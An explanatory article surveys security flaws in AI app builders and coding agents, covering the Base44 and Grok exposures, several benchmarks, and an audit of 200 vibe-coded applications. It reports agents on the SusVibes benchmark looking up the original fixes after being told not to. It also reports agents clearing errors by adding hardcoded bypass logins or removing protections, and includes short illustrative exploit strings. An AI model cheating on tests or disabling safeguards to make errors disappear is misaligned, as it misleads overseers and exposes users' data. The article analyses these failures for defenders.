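Base44 offered three access settings. The default let anyone sign up. The second had "private" in its name but also let people register themselves, so in practice it was public. Only the third kept outsiders out. It required users to be invited and to log in through single sign-on (SSO), in which an employer's login system confirms who they are.

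The attack needed no special skill:

1. Wiz's researchers found the documentation of Base44's API on the open web. It listed one address for registering a user and another for confirming the user's email.
2. Both addresses required the application's ID, a string of random-looking characters. Base44 included this ID in a file path that anyone visiting the application could see.
3. The researchers chose an application that accepted only SSO and sent its ID to the registration address with an email address and password of their own. Base44 emailed them a code, they sent it back, and the server marked the account as verified.
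4. They went to the application's login page and got in.

The server never looked at the application's privacy setting before creating the account. In a simplified sketch, which is not Base44's actual code, the missing check would take two lines:

```python
@app.post("/api/apps/<app_id>/auth/register")
def register(app_id):
    project = App.query.get_or_404(app_id)
    if not project.allows_signup:   # the missing check
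        abort(403)
    create_account(project, request.json["email"])
```

Base44 used an emailed code to verify that the researchers controlled the address they had given, but it did not check whether the address's owner was allowed to join the application. This was an authorization failure, although Wiz's description of it as an authentication bypass is right in the sense that the researchers avoided the employer's login system. Anyone with an account could enter the application, so Base44 should have checked for permission at registration. Longer or better hidden IDs would not have solved the problem, for the reason OWASP gives about random identifiers in general.

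Wiz notes that all applications on such a platform share the vendor's infrastructure, so a single flaw can endanger them all. Sharing infrastructure also makes flaws much easier to fix. Wiz reported the problem on 9 July and confirmed the next day that outsiders could no longer register for private applications. Customers did not need to do anything, and Wix found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

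Repairing Lovable's servers doesn't fix flaws in the applications its customers generate. The Next Web counts the April exposure as Lovable's third documented security incident, but the other two concerned customers' applications: the open databases of 2025, and the exam application in which Taimur Khan found 16 flaws. The worst of those flaws was reversed login logic, which admitted anonymous visitors and blocked people who had logged in. A week before the April disclosure, Lovable had announced a partnership with the security firm Aikido to let customers test their own applications for weaknesses, but those tests would not have revealed that Lovable's API was exposing the applications' source code.

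### Grok's unguessable addresses

SpaceXSI added an app builder to its chatbot, Grok, on 28 July 2026. Users describe an application and publish it from the same chat. In November, the security firm Claroc reported finding more than 35,000 of these applications open to anyone.

Claroc and most of the press call the product Grok Build. According to Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok*, Grok's account on X objected that the report concerned the app builder on grok.com, not Grok Build. The name also makes the report easy to confuse with an unrelated case. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in July a researcher found the Grok Build coding assistant uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. Those uploads happened without a sharing link, and the company promised to delete them.

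Each application published from the chat gets an address made of random words. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* puts the randomness at up to 38 bits, or about 275 billion combinations, so guessing addresses one by one is hopeless. Claroc didn't have to guess. The random words came before the domain name, as in the first of these invented addresses:

```
https://amber-canoe-violin-harbour.grok.me/
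https://share.example.com/amber-canoe-violin-harbour
```

Before opening a page, a browser looks up the server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. For the first link, that name includes the random words, but for the second it is only `share.example.com`, and the browser sends the rest of the link to the server over an encrypted connection. Companies known as passive DNS services record these lookups and let customers search them. A Grok link sent to one colleague could therefore appear in a searchable database even if neither person posted it anywhere.

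### What 94.7 percent measures

Popular AI (2026), in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data*, gives the full count:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses found under grok.me | 43,601 |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 |
| Applications still online | 37,571 |
| Opened without a login | 35,578 |
| Required a login | 1,993 |

The widely quoted 94.7 percent is the share of open applications among the 37,571 still online. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* gives the percentage shortly after the figure of 43,601 addresses, but the open applications make up only 81.6 percent of those. Nobody outside SpaceXSI knows what share of all applications made with Grok is open. The count leaves out applications that users never published, and probably many that only a few people ever visited.

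Most of the open applications were games, calculators and landing pages, which their makers presumably wanted people to see. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained internal or personal information and that about 2 percent exposed something of high or critical severity. It also estimated that 650 to 800 applications held private data, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Grok Build* as an extrapolation from a sample. *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026) gives that figure for the one-in-ten group, but a tenth of 35,578 is more than 3,500, and 650 to 800 is close to 2 percent.

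The serious confirmed cases included a Peruvian construction company's dashboard that held the results of 3,784 workers' medical examinations, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data*. Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* describes a briefing that included an intensive-care patient's laboratory results and ventilator status, and a contractor's timesheet whose code contained login details for 18 employees. Staff at SpaceXSI and its social network X had made 24 of the open applications. One contained an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency.

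### Private until published

SpaceXSI replied that applications stay private until their creators publish them, which requires several steps and accepting a legal notice. Claroc agrees that the owners of all 35,578 applications had published them. But in the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected, with "Invited users" and "Only you" as the alternatives. The two descriptions of the default can both be true, because an application started out private but became public if the user published it without changing that setting.

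The preselected option is a bad default for a work tool, though it can't explain every case. SpaceXSI says its employees' accounts start on "Only you". If so, the staff who published those 24 applications presumably changed the setting themselves. They may have wanted to show their work to colleagues and assumed that only people with the link could find it. The label "Anyone with the link" encourages that assumption, but the placement of the random words made it false.

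Claroc proposed making restricted access the default, using addresses that are harder to discover, and warning users whose application has a database but no login. Moving the random words to the end of the address would keep them out of DNS records, but a colleague could still forward the link. The warning seems the most useful of the three, since it would interrupt someone publishing medical records without bothering people who make games.

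Claroc contacted SpaceXSI on 8 November and published its report two days later. SpaceXSI took down its own 24 applications, but as of 12 November nobody had confirmed that it had changed the default or secured its customers' applications. A researcher had made a similar discovery about Meta's AI product Muse in October, showing that passive DNS records revealed some of its shared links. Meta switched off sharing immediately.

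Lovable, Bolt and Replit also create addresses that appear in DNS records. Claroc's co-founder Asaf Aprozper says, however, that Grok's applications held by far the most sensitive company data. Red Access's survey of several app builders in May had already found the same kind of accidental publication. SOFX reports that close to 2,000 of 380,000 publicly accessible assets appeared to expose private data.

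Claroc also had Grok build two applications with invented data to test how well the generated code protected it. The first, a shared contact list, let visitors add records without logging in. The second, a customer list for a sales team of four, required a Google login but didn't check whether the user belonged to the team, so anyone with a Google account could read, edit and delete the customer records. This time, AI certainly wrote the faulty code, but two applications are too few to show how often Grok's code has such flaws.

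## Five coding agents asked to build the same three applications

Grok generated both of Claroc's test applications. In December 2025, the security company Tenzai ran a larger experiment with five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. Each built a shop, a forum and a file server using the same prompts, programming languages and frameworks. Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, according to @IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026).

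| Agent | Vulnerabilities in three applications | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 13 | Some |
| Cursor | 13 | None |
| Replit | 13 | None |
| Devin | 14 | Some |
| Claude Code | 16 | The most |

The prompts described features and gave no security advice. To find flaws, the researchers ran three static analyzers on the code, had Tenzai's hacking agent and Claude Code attack the applications, and verified every finding by hand, according to their abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). The abstract gives the total number of flaws as 70.

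### No SQL injection, but open orders

None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection vulnerability, because the agents consistently used parameterized queries. The applications also had no exploitable cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. The agents often failed to sanitize user input before displaying it, but the frontend frameworks they used made it harmless.

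A framework can't supply authorization in the same way, because it has no information about who should see an order. The agents handled simple access rules reasonably well but did worse as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts described the rules clearly and in detail, according to the abstract.

In the shop that Codex built, the server made sure that shoppers could open only their own orders. It made no such check for any other role, so a seller could read every order in the system.

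### An ownership check that skips anonymous visitors

Claude Code made a related mistake in the route that deletes products from its shop. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the central lines, which are in PHP. The same logic in Python looks like this:

```python
@app.delete("/api/products/<int:product_id>")
def delete_product(product_id):
    product = Product.query.get_or_404(product_id)
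    user = logged_in_user()          # None for a stranger
    if user:
        if user.role != "admin" and product.seller_id != user.id:
            abort(403)
    db.session.delete(product)
    db.session.commit()
```

Suppose Alice sells a lamp in this shop. The result of a request to delete it depends on who sends the request:

| Sender | Result |
|---|---|
| Alice | Deleted |
| An administrator | Deleted |
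| Bob, another seller | Refused |
| Anyone who has not logged in | Deleted |

The ownership condition is correct, but it is inside a block that runs only for logged-in users. A request from a logged-out user skips the block and goes straight to the deletion, so Bob can delete Alice's lamp by logging out first.

Two more lines before the ownership check would repair the route:

```python
    if user is None:
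        abort(401)
```

The second-account test for the invoice route would not have caught this, because Bob is refused here too, as a second shopper would have been in Codex's shop. Catching both flaws requires testing requests from every kind of user, including a visitor with no account. Linkable's database rules had the same gap in May 2025.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Some of the other flaws involved rules that the prompts had left out. Tenzai asked for a link preview, a feature in which the server fetches a page that a user links to and shows a summary. An attacker can use this feature to make the server fetch an address inside the company's own network, such as `http://10.0.0.5/admin`, that the attacker can't reach directly. All five agents left the feature open to this attack, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Tenzai's researchers believe the agents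 would have avoided the flaw if the prompt had asked for a list of permitted addresses. They argue that without such a list, no universal rule separates legitimate addresses from malicious ones.

The prompts also did not require order quantities to be positive. Every agent except Codex accepted negative quantities, so an order for minus two lamps at $50 each came to minus $100. Cursor, Devin and Replit also let sellers list products at negative prices. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* remarks that one could blame the prompts for this. That is fair, but vibe coders will write prompts with the same omissions.

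Tenzai's researchers worried most about standard protections that the agents rarely tried to add. None of the 15 applications had adequate protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor is logged in. Fourteen did not limit password guesses. Claude Code added a limit to the other, but an attacker could evade it by changing a request header.

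### How much fifteen applications can show

The differences between the agents are too small to rank them. Claude Code produced 16 flaws and Codex 13, an average difference of one per application, and each agent built each application only once. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study for the security company IOActive, Flood (2026) describes repeating prompts five times at a setting that makes the output more random. In 13.8 percent of the tests, the same model wrote fully secure code in one run and fully vulnerable code in another. A second round of Tenzai's experiment could easily have produced a different order. Tenzai's Ori David similarly told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that there was no real winner.

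Tenzai did not ask human programmers to build the same shop, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents did worse than people would have. The company sells automated security testing, and its main advice was to test applications. Human verification makes inflated counts less likely, but outsiders still have to trust Tenzai's judgment of what counts as a flaw. AI companies have released successors to the models behind the five agents since December 2025.

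Two later experiments support the main finding, although security companies ran these as well. In March 2026, DryRun Security (2026) reported on a test in which Claude, Codex and Gemini each built a family allergy tracker and a racing game, one feature at a time. Of the 30 sets of changes the agents submitted, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. All three agents left broken access control in both applications, mostly in routes that performed destructive or sensitive operations without requiring a login, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026). In the game, they wrote a working login check for ordinary requests but never connected it to the WebSocket, a separate channel that carries live messages between browser and server, so those messages bypassed the check, as some requests did in Claude Code's shop.

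The security company Theori tested larger applications in July 2026. It had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications, then used working attacks to confirm 434 flaws from 8,827 raw detections, which included many duplicates. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that injection flaws barely appeared. IDOR, the flaw in the invoice route, made up 11 percent of the findings in small applications and 28 percent in a content-management system that the models rewrote from old PHP code. The models had hundreds of addresses to protect and missed a few each time. Tenzai's three small applications may therefore understate the problem in larger software. However, IDOR's share of the findings can also rise because other flaws become rarer.

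### Working code and secure code

Tenzai's count of flaws does not show how well the applications worked. SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests function and security on the same piece of code. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its tasks from vulnerabilities that developers of real open-source Python projects had made and later fixed:

1. The researchers remove the feature that contained the vulnerability from the project.
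2. The agent receives a description of the feature, the rest of the project and a set of functional tests, and writes the feature again.
3. The researchers run the functional tests and a second set of security tests that the agent has not seen.

The functional score is the share of tasks in which the new code passes the functional tests. The secure score is the share in which it passes both the functional and the security tests. Dividing the secure score by the functional score gives the proportion of working solutions that are also secure. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 agents on 186 tasks. The agent with the highest functional score, 57 percent, had a secure score of only 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

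The security company Endor Labs runs the same benchmark on commercial agents and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. In March, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.4 percent for function and 7.8 percent for security (Compagna, 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?*). The newest leading score, reported in September, is 37.4 percent (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*).

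| Agent and model | Date (2026) | Functional (%) | Secure (%) | Working solutions that are secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.4 | 7.8 | 9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March | 62.6 | 17.3 | 28 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |

In April, Compagna wrote that agents were getting better at writing working code but not safe code. That was out of date by September, because the best secure score had more than doubled. Even so, 57 percent of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests. Haynes points out that a team using such an agent has to review every working solution, because nothing marks the secure ones.

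The scores from March and September are not strictly comparable because Endor Labs changed its scoring in between, partly in response to cheating. Each project's version history still contained the developers' original fix, and some agents looked it up after Endor Labs had told them not to. SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 163 of 200 tasks. Endor Labs later found agents reproducing fixes from memory, and it now excludes some tasks from the score and keeps them only to detect cheating. It also corrected errors in how it scored the security tests. On its leaderboard, the March result for Cursor with Opus 4.6 is now 84.9 percent for function and 11.2 percent for security. Fable 5.1's security score is still more than three times as high, so the improvement is probably real.

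SusVibes can't show how agents compare with people. Every task comes from a feature that human developers once got wrong, so the original human code would fail every time. For the same reason, agents' failure rates on SusVibes don't apply to ordinary programming, where many tasks offer less opportunity for a security mistake.

The benchmark is also a poor measure of authorization because the version Endor Labs adopted combines 77 types of weakness in its overall score. An agent could raise its score by handling file paths and database queries more carefully while still omitting just as many ownership checks. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that models understand well-documented flaws better, but that these flaws are also simpler and take less context to fix. That would make authorization one of the slower areas to improve, though the published totals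 don't show whether it is.

### What IOActive and Veracode counted

IOActive's study is much larger than Tenzai's. Flood gave 730 prompts to 27 systems, ranging from small open models to Claude Code and Codex, and collected 19,710 code samples in 27 languages. Automated detectors gave each sample two points if it was secure, one if partly protected and none if vulnerable. The average score was just under 60 percent, though the exact figure varies slightly within the report, and 31.6 percent of the samples scored zero.

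Some of the results behind those totals come from only a few prompts. Flood reports broken access control in 50 of 54 Ruby samples, or 92.6 percent, but those samples come from just two prompts, each answered by 27 systems. The study also reports SQL injection in all 27 JavaScript samples tested for it, all from one prompt. This seems to contradict Tenzai, but the prompt may have been unusually likely to produce the flaw, or the detector may have flagged safe code.

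Automated detectors are particularly unreliable for authorization. A detector can identify code that lacks an ownership check, but it can't determine from an isolated sample whether the finished application would enforce ownership elsewhere. Theori's results are a reason for caution, since only about 5 percent of its raw detections remained after it removed duplicates and tried to exploit the rest.

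Another weakness of the scoring is that IOActive judged the security of the code without testing whether it worked, so a model could score well by writing less. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8 percent, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9 percent, but it is probably not the safest choice for building a shop. The same model can also score differently in another harness. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7 percent inside the Codex application, and 83.8 percent with added security instructions.

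Articles about AI-written code often quote a failure rate of 45 percent. TechRadar's *Nearly half of all code generated by AI* reports that the figure comes from the security company Veracode, which gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models. The tasks tested only for SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a server's records. The 45 percent figure is therefore not evidence about missing authorization checks, since a model could have passed every task and still have written the invoice route without its ownership condition.

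### An insecure change that passes its tests

Coding agents often run a project's tests to decide whether they have finished. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for cases in which an agent's change passed the functional checks and was still insecure. They call these silent failures. One of them involved a program that put a user's text into a command for the operating system. The agent's task was to make this safe, and its change resembled the following invented example:

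```python
# Before
host = request.args["host"]
os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)

# After
target = request.args["host"]
if len(target) > 100:
    abort(400)
os.system("ping -c 1 " + target)
```

The agent has renamed a variable and limited the length of the text. A functional test that sends `example.com` passes before and after the change. An attacker can send `example.com; cat secrets.txt`, which is well under 100 characters. The semicolon starts a second command, and the server runs it.

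Bai and colleagues gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable runs. Automated security tools flagged 252 changes that had passed the functional checks, and the researchers manually confirmed 170 as silent failures. That is about one run in six, but the researchers chose many of the tasks to find new kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate of the rate in everyday work.

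In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent omitted a necessary protection or kept a dangerous command. In another 36, it added a protection that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 52, it introduced a new vulnerability. Missing authorization most resembles 22 omissions in which the existing code contained no sign of the protection, and the agent had to infer it from the purpose of the task.

Four of the frameworks divided the work among several copies of the model with different roles, often including a reviewer. The reviewers rarely caught the flaws. In one task, the planner did not restrict which folder users could read files from, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that the feature was complete. None of them had the restriction on a list of things to check. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, and a current one would probably make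 fewer of these mistakes. But a test that sends only harmless requests would still not reveal the mistakes it did make.

Bai and colleagues probably missed most authorization failures like the one in the invoice route. Their tools looked for dangerous commands, especially alongside text from users, and the invoice route has no such commands.

### Counting the checks that should exist

Tenzai, DryRun and Theori all found missing or incomplete authorization checks when agents built whole applications. The flaws appeared with different agents, prompts and testing methods, and two of the three companies confirmed their findings by hand or with working attacks. Coding agents therefore leave such gaps, even when the instructions describe the access rules.

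None of these experiments measures how often coding agents leave out authorization checks. Codex's open order records may count as a single flaw in Tenzai's total, although they exposed every customer. The total also leaves out the routes where Codex wrote the check correctly. If two routes lack a required ownership check, the failure rate is 5 percent in a shop with 40 routes that need one, but 50 percent in a shop with four. Calculating the rate requires a list of all the routes that need a check, which someone has to write from the application's access rules before testing begins. Human programmers would then have to build the same shop, tested against the same list, to show whether an agent omits more checks than they do.

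## An audit of 200 deployed applications and a replay of their mistakes

Deng and colleagues audited 200 applications that people had built with Claude Code or Lovable and put online, whereas the shops and forums that agents built for Tenzai never had real customers. The audit confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. For 70 flaws, they also restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and had an agent build the same feature again. They varied the prompt, the model and the harness to see which changes kept the flaw from returning.

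### From 74,800 repositories to 200 applications

Public code is seldom labeled with its author, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that AI coding tools leave behind. Claude Code projects often contain a folder named `.claude`, for example, and Lovable puts its name in the page's metadata. The search found 74,800 repositories, of which 38,078 remained after they removed tutorials, very small projects and projects with almost no documentation.

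They then read each project's history, which GitHub stores as a series of saved changes called commits. A project counted as vibe-coded if AI had written the first commit and at least 90 percent of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 projects. The threshold doesn't measure whether anyone reviewed the code, so a project would also count if a professional had Claude Code write everything and then reviewed every line.

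Of the 9,041 projects, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The 200 audited applications are a random sample of the 984.

Four AI auditors examined each application. Two were Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, and two were GitHub Copilot with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Each agent worked once with a set of security skills from OpenAI and once with a popular community set. (A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.) The audits took 128 hours of computing time and produced far more reports than real flaws:

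| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the four auditors | 11,150 |
| Duplicates merged, human-written flaws removed | 2,125 |
| Passed by a validation agent | 1,287 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 1,186 |

The validation agent traced whether a user's input could reach the vulnerable line, looked for protections along the way, and tried to send a harmless test request to the live site. Two researchers with security expertise then reviewed the reports it passed on and rejected only 101. Their review removed some false alarms, but it could not recover flaws that all four auditors had missed or that the validation agent had wrongly thrown out.

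An earlier version of the paper lists rules for discarding reports that take account of protections elsewhere in the application. A report of a missing check in the server code counted as a false alarm if Row Level Security in the database enforced the same restriction.

### Broken access control in 64 percent of the applications

Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91 percent of the applications and rated about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities high or critical. Broken access control was the largest class, with 339 flaws across 128 of the 200 applications (64 percent). Each of those applications let someone do something they should not have been able to do. The 91 percent figure gets more attention, but a single minor flaw is enough for an application to count toward it.

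The earlier version drew on a slightly different collection of projects and counted 1,471 vulnerabilities in 200 applications. More than four in five of the access-control flaws among them were in server code, as was the flaw in the invoice route. Applications with more than 100,000 lines of code had 13 vulnerabilities on average, against two in those with fewer than 2,000 lines, but the small ones had many more per line. A short program can still have a login, a database and a page of user records, so it needs most of the same protections as a long one.

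All of this comes from open-source projects made with two tools. People who publish their source code may be more careful than the average Lovable customer, or they may be hobbyists who take less care because they expect no visitors, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The filters also favoured projects with documentation and a reasonable number of commits, so the sample probably leaves out the most careless work.

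The audit can't show that people would have done better, because Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications in the same way. In the earlier version, they used OWASP's statistics as a substitute. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74 percent of applications, and the earlier audit found it in 75.5 percent. Much of this twentyfold difference could come from the method. OWASP's figures combine tests that other organisations ran on other kinds of software, whereas each vibe-coded application got four AI audits with access to its full source code. The same four auditors might also find many flaws in a website that a small company wrote by hand in 2019.

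Other research does not fill the gap. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, describes earlier head-to-head security studies as narrow. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that the vulnerabilities AI introduced had a median severity of 7.0, compared with 7.1 for those that people introduced, but these figures do not show how often either introduced them. A fair comparison would need human-written applications of similar size and purpose, audited in the same way by reviewers who did not know which applications were written by people.

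### Eight failure modes

For every vulnerability, two researchers read the code, its history and the comments around it, and recorded the flaw's apparent cause. They then grouped these causes into eight failure modes. The current version of the paper attributes 55.5 percent of the flaws to one of these, hidden security rules. The table gives the full breakdown from the earlier version, where this share was lower.

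| Failure mode | What happens | Share of 1,471 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that nobody stated | 43.9% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something fit only for a demonstration | 16.1% |
| Function-fix side effects | A repair for a visible error weakens a protection | 14.5% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some of the code that needs it | 12.6% |
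| Forgotten obligations | Temporary code goes live unfinished | 6.9% |
| User-dependent security | The agent relies on the user to take a step, and the user doesn't | 4.6% |
| Insecure instructions | The project's own instructions ask for something unsafe | 0.7% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that does not exist | 0.6% |

Some of these mistakes are easy to recognize from a single example. An application called fuyou stored users' access tokens in the browser after passing them through a function named `encrypt`, which only converted them to base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. According to a comment, this was for a demo. In my-board-app, the agent wrote a backup feature that saved the database to a file, and left the owner to keep that file out of the public repository. The owner published the file, which included password hashes. In a project called Dune, the agent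 encrypted an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, because the project's instruction file required it. Lonic-Flex called an encryption function that doesn't exist in its programming language. The call failed, the error handling hid the failure, and the application kept storing its secrets without effective encryption.

Deng and colleagues group the eight modes into defects of memory, objective and knowledge. These names suggest more about the model's internals than the evidence supports, since the researchers inferred the causes from finished code. A comment saying "for demo" is good evidence of why the agent chose a weak design. When a check is missing and no comment explains why, the natural label is a hidden security rule, but the agent may have known the rule and not applied it for some other reason. That category, the largest, may therefore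 contain many flaws whose cause can't be determined from the code.

### Protection for the new routes only

FrameOps extracts still frames from videos and transcribes speech. At some point its agent added a new group of routes and a function that rejects requests without an API key, a secret string that identifies the calling program. In Python, the result would look roughly like this:

```python
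api_v1 = Blueprint("api_v1", __name__, url_prefix="/api/v1")

@api_v1.before_request
def require_api_key():
    if not valid_key(request.headers.get("X-API-Key")):
        abort(401)

# Older routes, outside the new group
@app.post("/extract-frames")
def extract_frames():
    ...

@app.post("/transcribe")
def transcribe():
    ...
```

The function `require_api_key` runs before every route in the `api_v1` group, but not before the older routes, which belong to the application itself. FrameOps had 11 of these older routes, and anyone could still use them without a key. A test of the new feature would pass because the new routes do reject callers without a key.

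Attaching the function to `app` instead of `api_v1` would protect every route, old and new. The developer would then have to exempt public pages, but somebody would notice a forgotten exemption, as with Supabase's new default.

An agent can also add a route without a protection that neighbouring routes already have. Several client companies shared PhantomOS, and its existing routes checked which company a request came from. The agent left this check out of a new route for AI-generated insights, so one company could manipulate another's data. This is the same kind of flaw as the invoice one, but here the agent could have copied the correct pattern from elsewhere in the project.

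Agents also copy insecure patterns from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. Every agent they tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. The rate of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average in C and C++ projects, but the difference was much smaller in web applications. The web flaws that spread most involved badly protected passwords, file paths and cross-site scripting, so the study is weak evidence about authorization. Still, an agent adding a twelfth route to an application with 11 unprotected ones could copy their missing checks.

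### A login without a password

BoxCostPro's sign-in route finds the user by email address. At that stage of the project, the table of users had no column for passwords, so the agent left itself a note. This is a shortened version in Python:

```python
@app.post("/api/auth/signin")
def sign_in():
    user = find_user(request.json["email"])
    # TODO: check the password once the table stores one
    start_session(user)
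    return jsonify(ok=True)
```

Programmers use "TODO" to mark unfinished work, and this application went online with that work still undone. Anyone who knew Alice's email address could log in as Alice. This authentication failure also defeats authorization. The repaired invoice route compares the invoice's owner with `current_user`, so Bob passes the check for Alice's invoices once he has signed in as her.

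Honest users also won't notice the flaw, because it only shows when someone enters a wrong password. Searching the code for "TODO" before release would have found it in seconds. That makes forgotten obligations the easiest of the eight modes to catch, if the agent left a note and someone looks for it.

### A bypass to clear an error

An application called IPC used Supabase to check passwords. When that stopped working, the agent wrote a second way in. The credentials below are invented:

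```python
@app.post("/api/bypass-login")
def bypass_login():
    # Supabase login is broken, so check here
    if (request.json["email"] == "owner@example.com"
            and request.json["password"] == "Summer-2026"):
        return jsonify(success=True)
    abort(401)
```

To the user, who had reported being unable to log in, this solved the problem. But the password was in the source code of a public repository, where anyone could read it. Changing the password in Supabase would not help, because this route does not check the password with Supabase.

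Agents fixed other errors in the same way. When uploads failed in qart-nfc-production, the upload route was added to a list of addresses that needed no login. Adding `USING (true)` to the shop's orders table so that Alice's page would load again is the same kind of repair, made in the database. Login errors and refused requests often mean that a protection is working. If an agent's only goal is to clear the error, removing the protection is often the quicker way to do it.

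### A rule that nobody stated

Vecto-Pilot has a diagnostics page that requests some data and displays it. The central lines, slightly simplified, are in JavaScript:

```javascript
const data = await res.json()
const text = JSON.stringify(data, null, 2)
window.document.write(`<pre>${text}</pre>`)
```

The last line inserts the text into the page as HTML, so the browser also runs any script that the data contains. Frameworks prevented this vulnerability, called cross-site scripting, in Tenzai's experiment. `document.write` bypasses the framework, so the agent needed to escape the text itself, which means converting it so that the browser displays any script instead of running it. Someone asking for a diagnostics page is unlikely to specify this.

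Most missing authorization checks belong in this category too. In my-board-app, the route that recalculates the list of trending hashtags had no login or permission check, so anyone could call it. Whoever asked for the feature presumably described the hashtag list and didn't mention who should have access.

Some hidden rules are harder for a model to infer than others. Escaping external data is a general rule found in security guides, and a model can apply it without knowing anything about the application. The rule that customers may see only their own invoices is obvious to a person, but the model has to infer it from the word "invoices". A model can't work out from security knowledge whether regional managers at a particular company may read each other's sales figures, so the agent has to ask about rules like this.

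### Building 70 features again

An audit can show which flaws exist but not what would have prevented them, so Deng and colleagues went back to the point in each project's history just before the flaw appeared. If the commit that introduced the flaw also contained large unrelated changes, they removed only the vulnerable part. They then asked an agent to build the same feature and checked by hand whether the same flaw, or a similar one, appeared again.

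The baseline was a default agent with a prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Three runs of each of the 70 flaws in each of the eight configurations made 1,680 runs, or 210 per configuration. The earlier version of the paper had reported a smaller replay, with 15 flaws from three applications and 45 runs per configuration. Both sets of results are worth seeing together:

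| Change from the baseline | Flaw returned, 15 flaws (%) | Flaw returned, 70 flaws (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25.7 |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 13 | 11.0 |
| Security-hardening skill | 22 | 11.9 |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 33 | 22.9 |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 18 | 23.8 |
| Stronger model | 33 | 26.2 |
| Weaker model | 40 | 39.5 |
| Detailed professional prompt | 56 | 45.7 |

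The 22.9 percent figure for well-structured code follows from the total of 434 runs in which the flaw returned. With 210 runs per configuration, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points. By that standard, the production-ready prompt and the hardening skill clearly helped in the larger replay, while the weaker model and the professional prompt clearly made results worse. The other three changes made no detectable difference.

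Asking the agent to check its own work helped much less in the larger replay than in the small one. In the small replay, the request cut the rate at which flaws returned by more than half, so it looked like one of the best measures available. In the larger replay, which covered 70 flaws, the flaw returned in 50 runs with the request and 54 without it. The evidence for having the agent review its own changes is therefore weak, at least when the request is just a sentence added to the original prompt.

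The stronger model's result is surprising because the weaker one did so much worse. In the small replay, the stronger model had reintroduced fewer flaws caused by a lack of knowledge but more caused by putting a working feature ahead of security. If that pattern is real, the two effects could cancel out. But the samples are tiny, and the increase in the second group was only from six of 15 runs to ten. Even the larger replay has only about nine flaws per failure mode, and the three runs of each flaw tend to have the same outcome. The totals for each configuration are somewhat reliable, but there is very little support for claiming that a particular prompt prevents a particular failure mode.

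Deng and colleagues selected flaws that had already happened once and that they could reproduce, so the baseline rate of 25.7 percent does not measure the chance that an agent gets a given feature wrong. A run also counted as a success if the agent avoided the original flaw but introduced a different one. The rates are useful mainly for comparing the configurations.

### What "production-ready" adds

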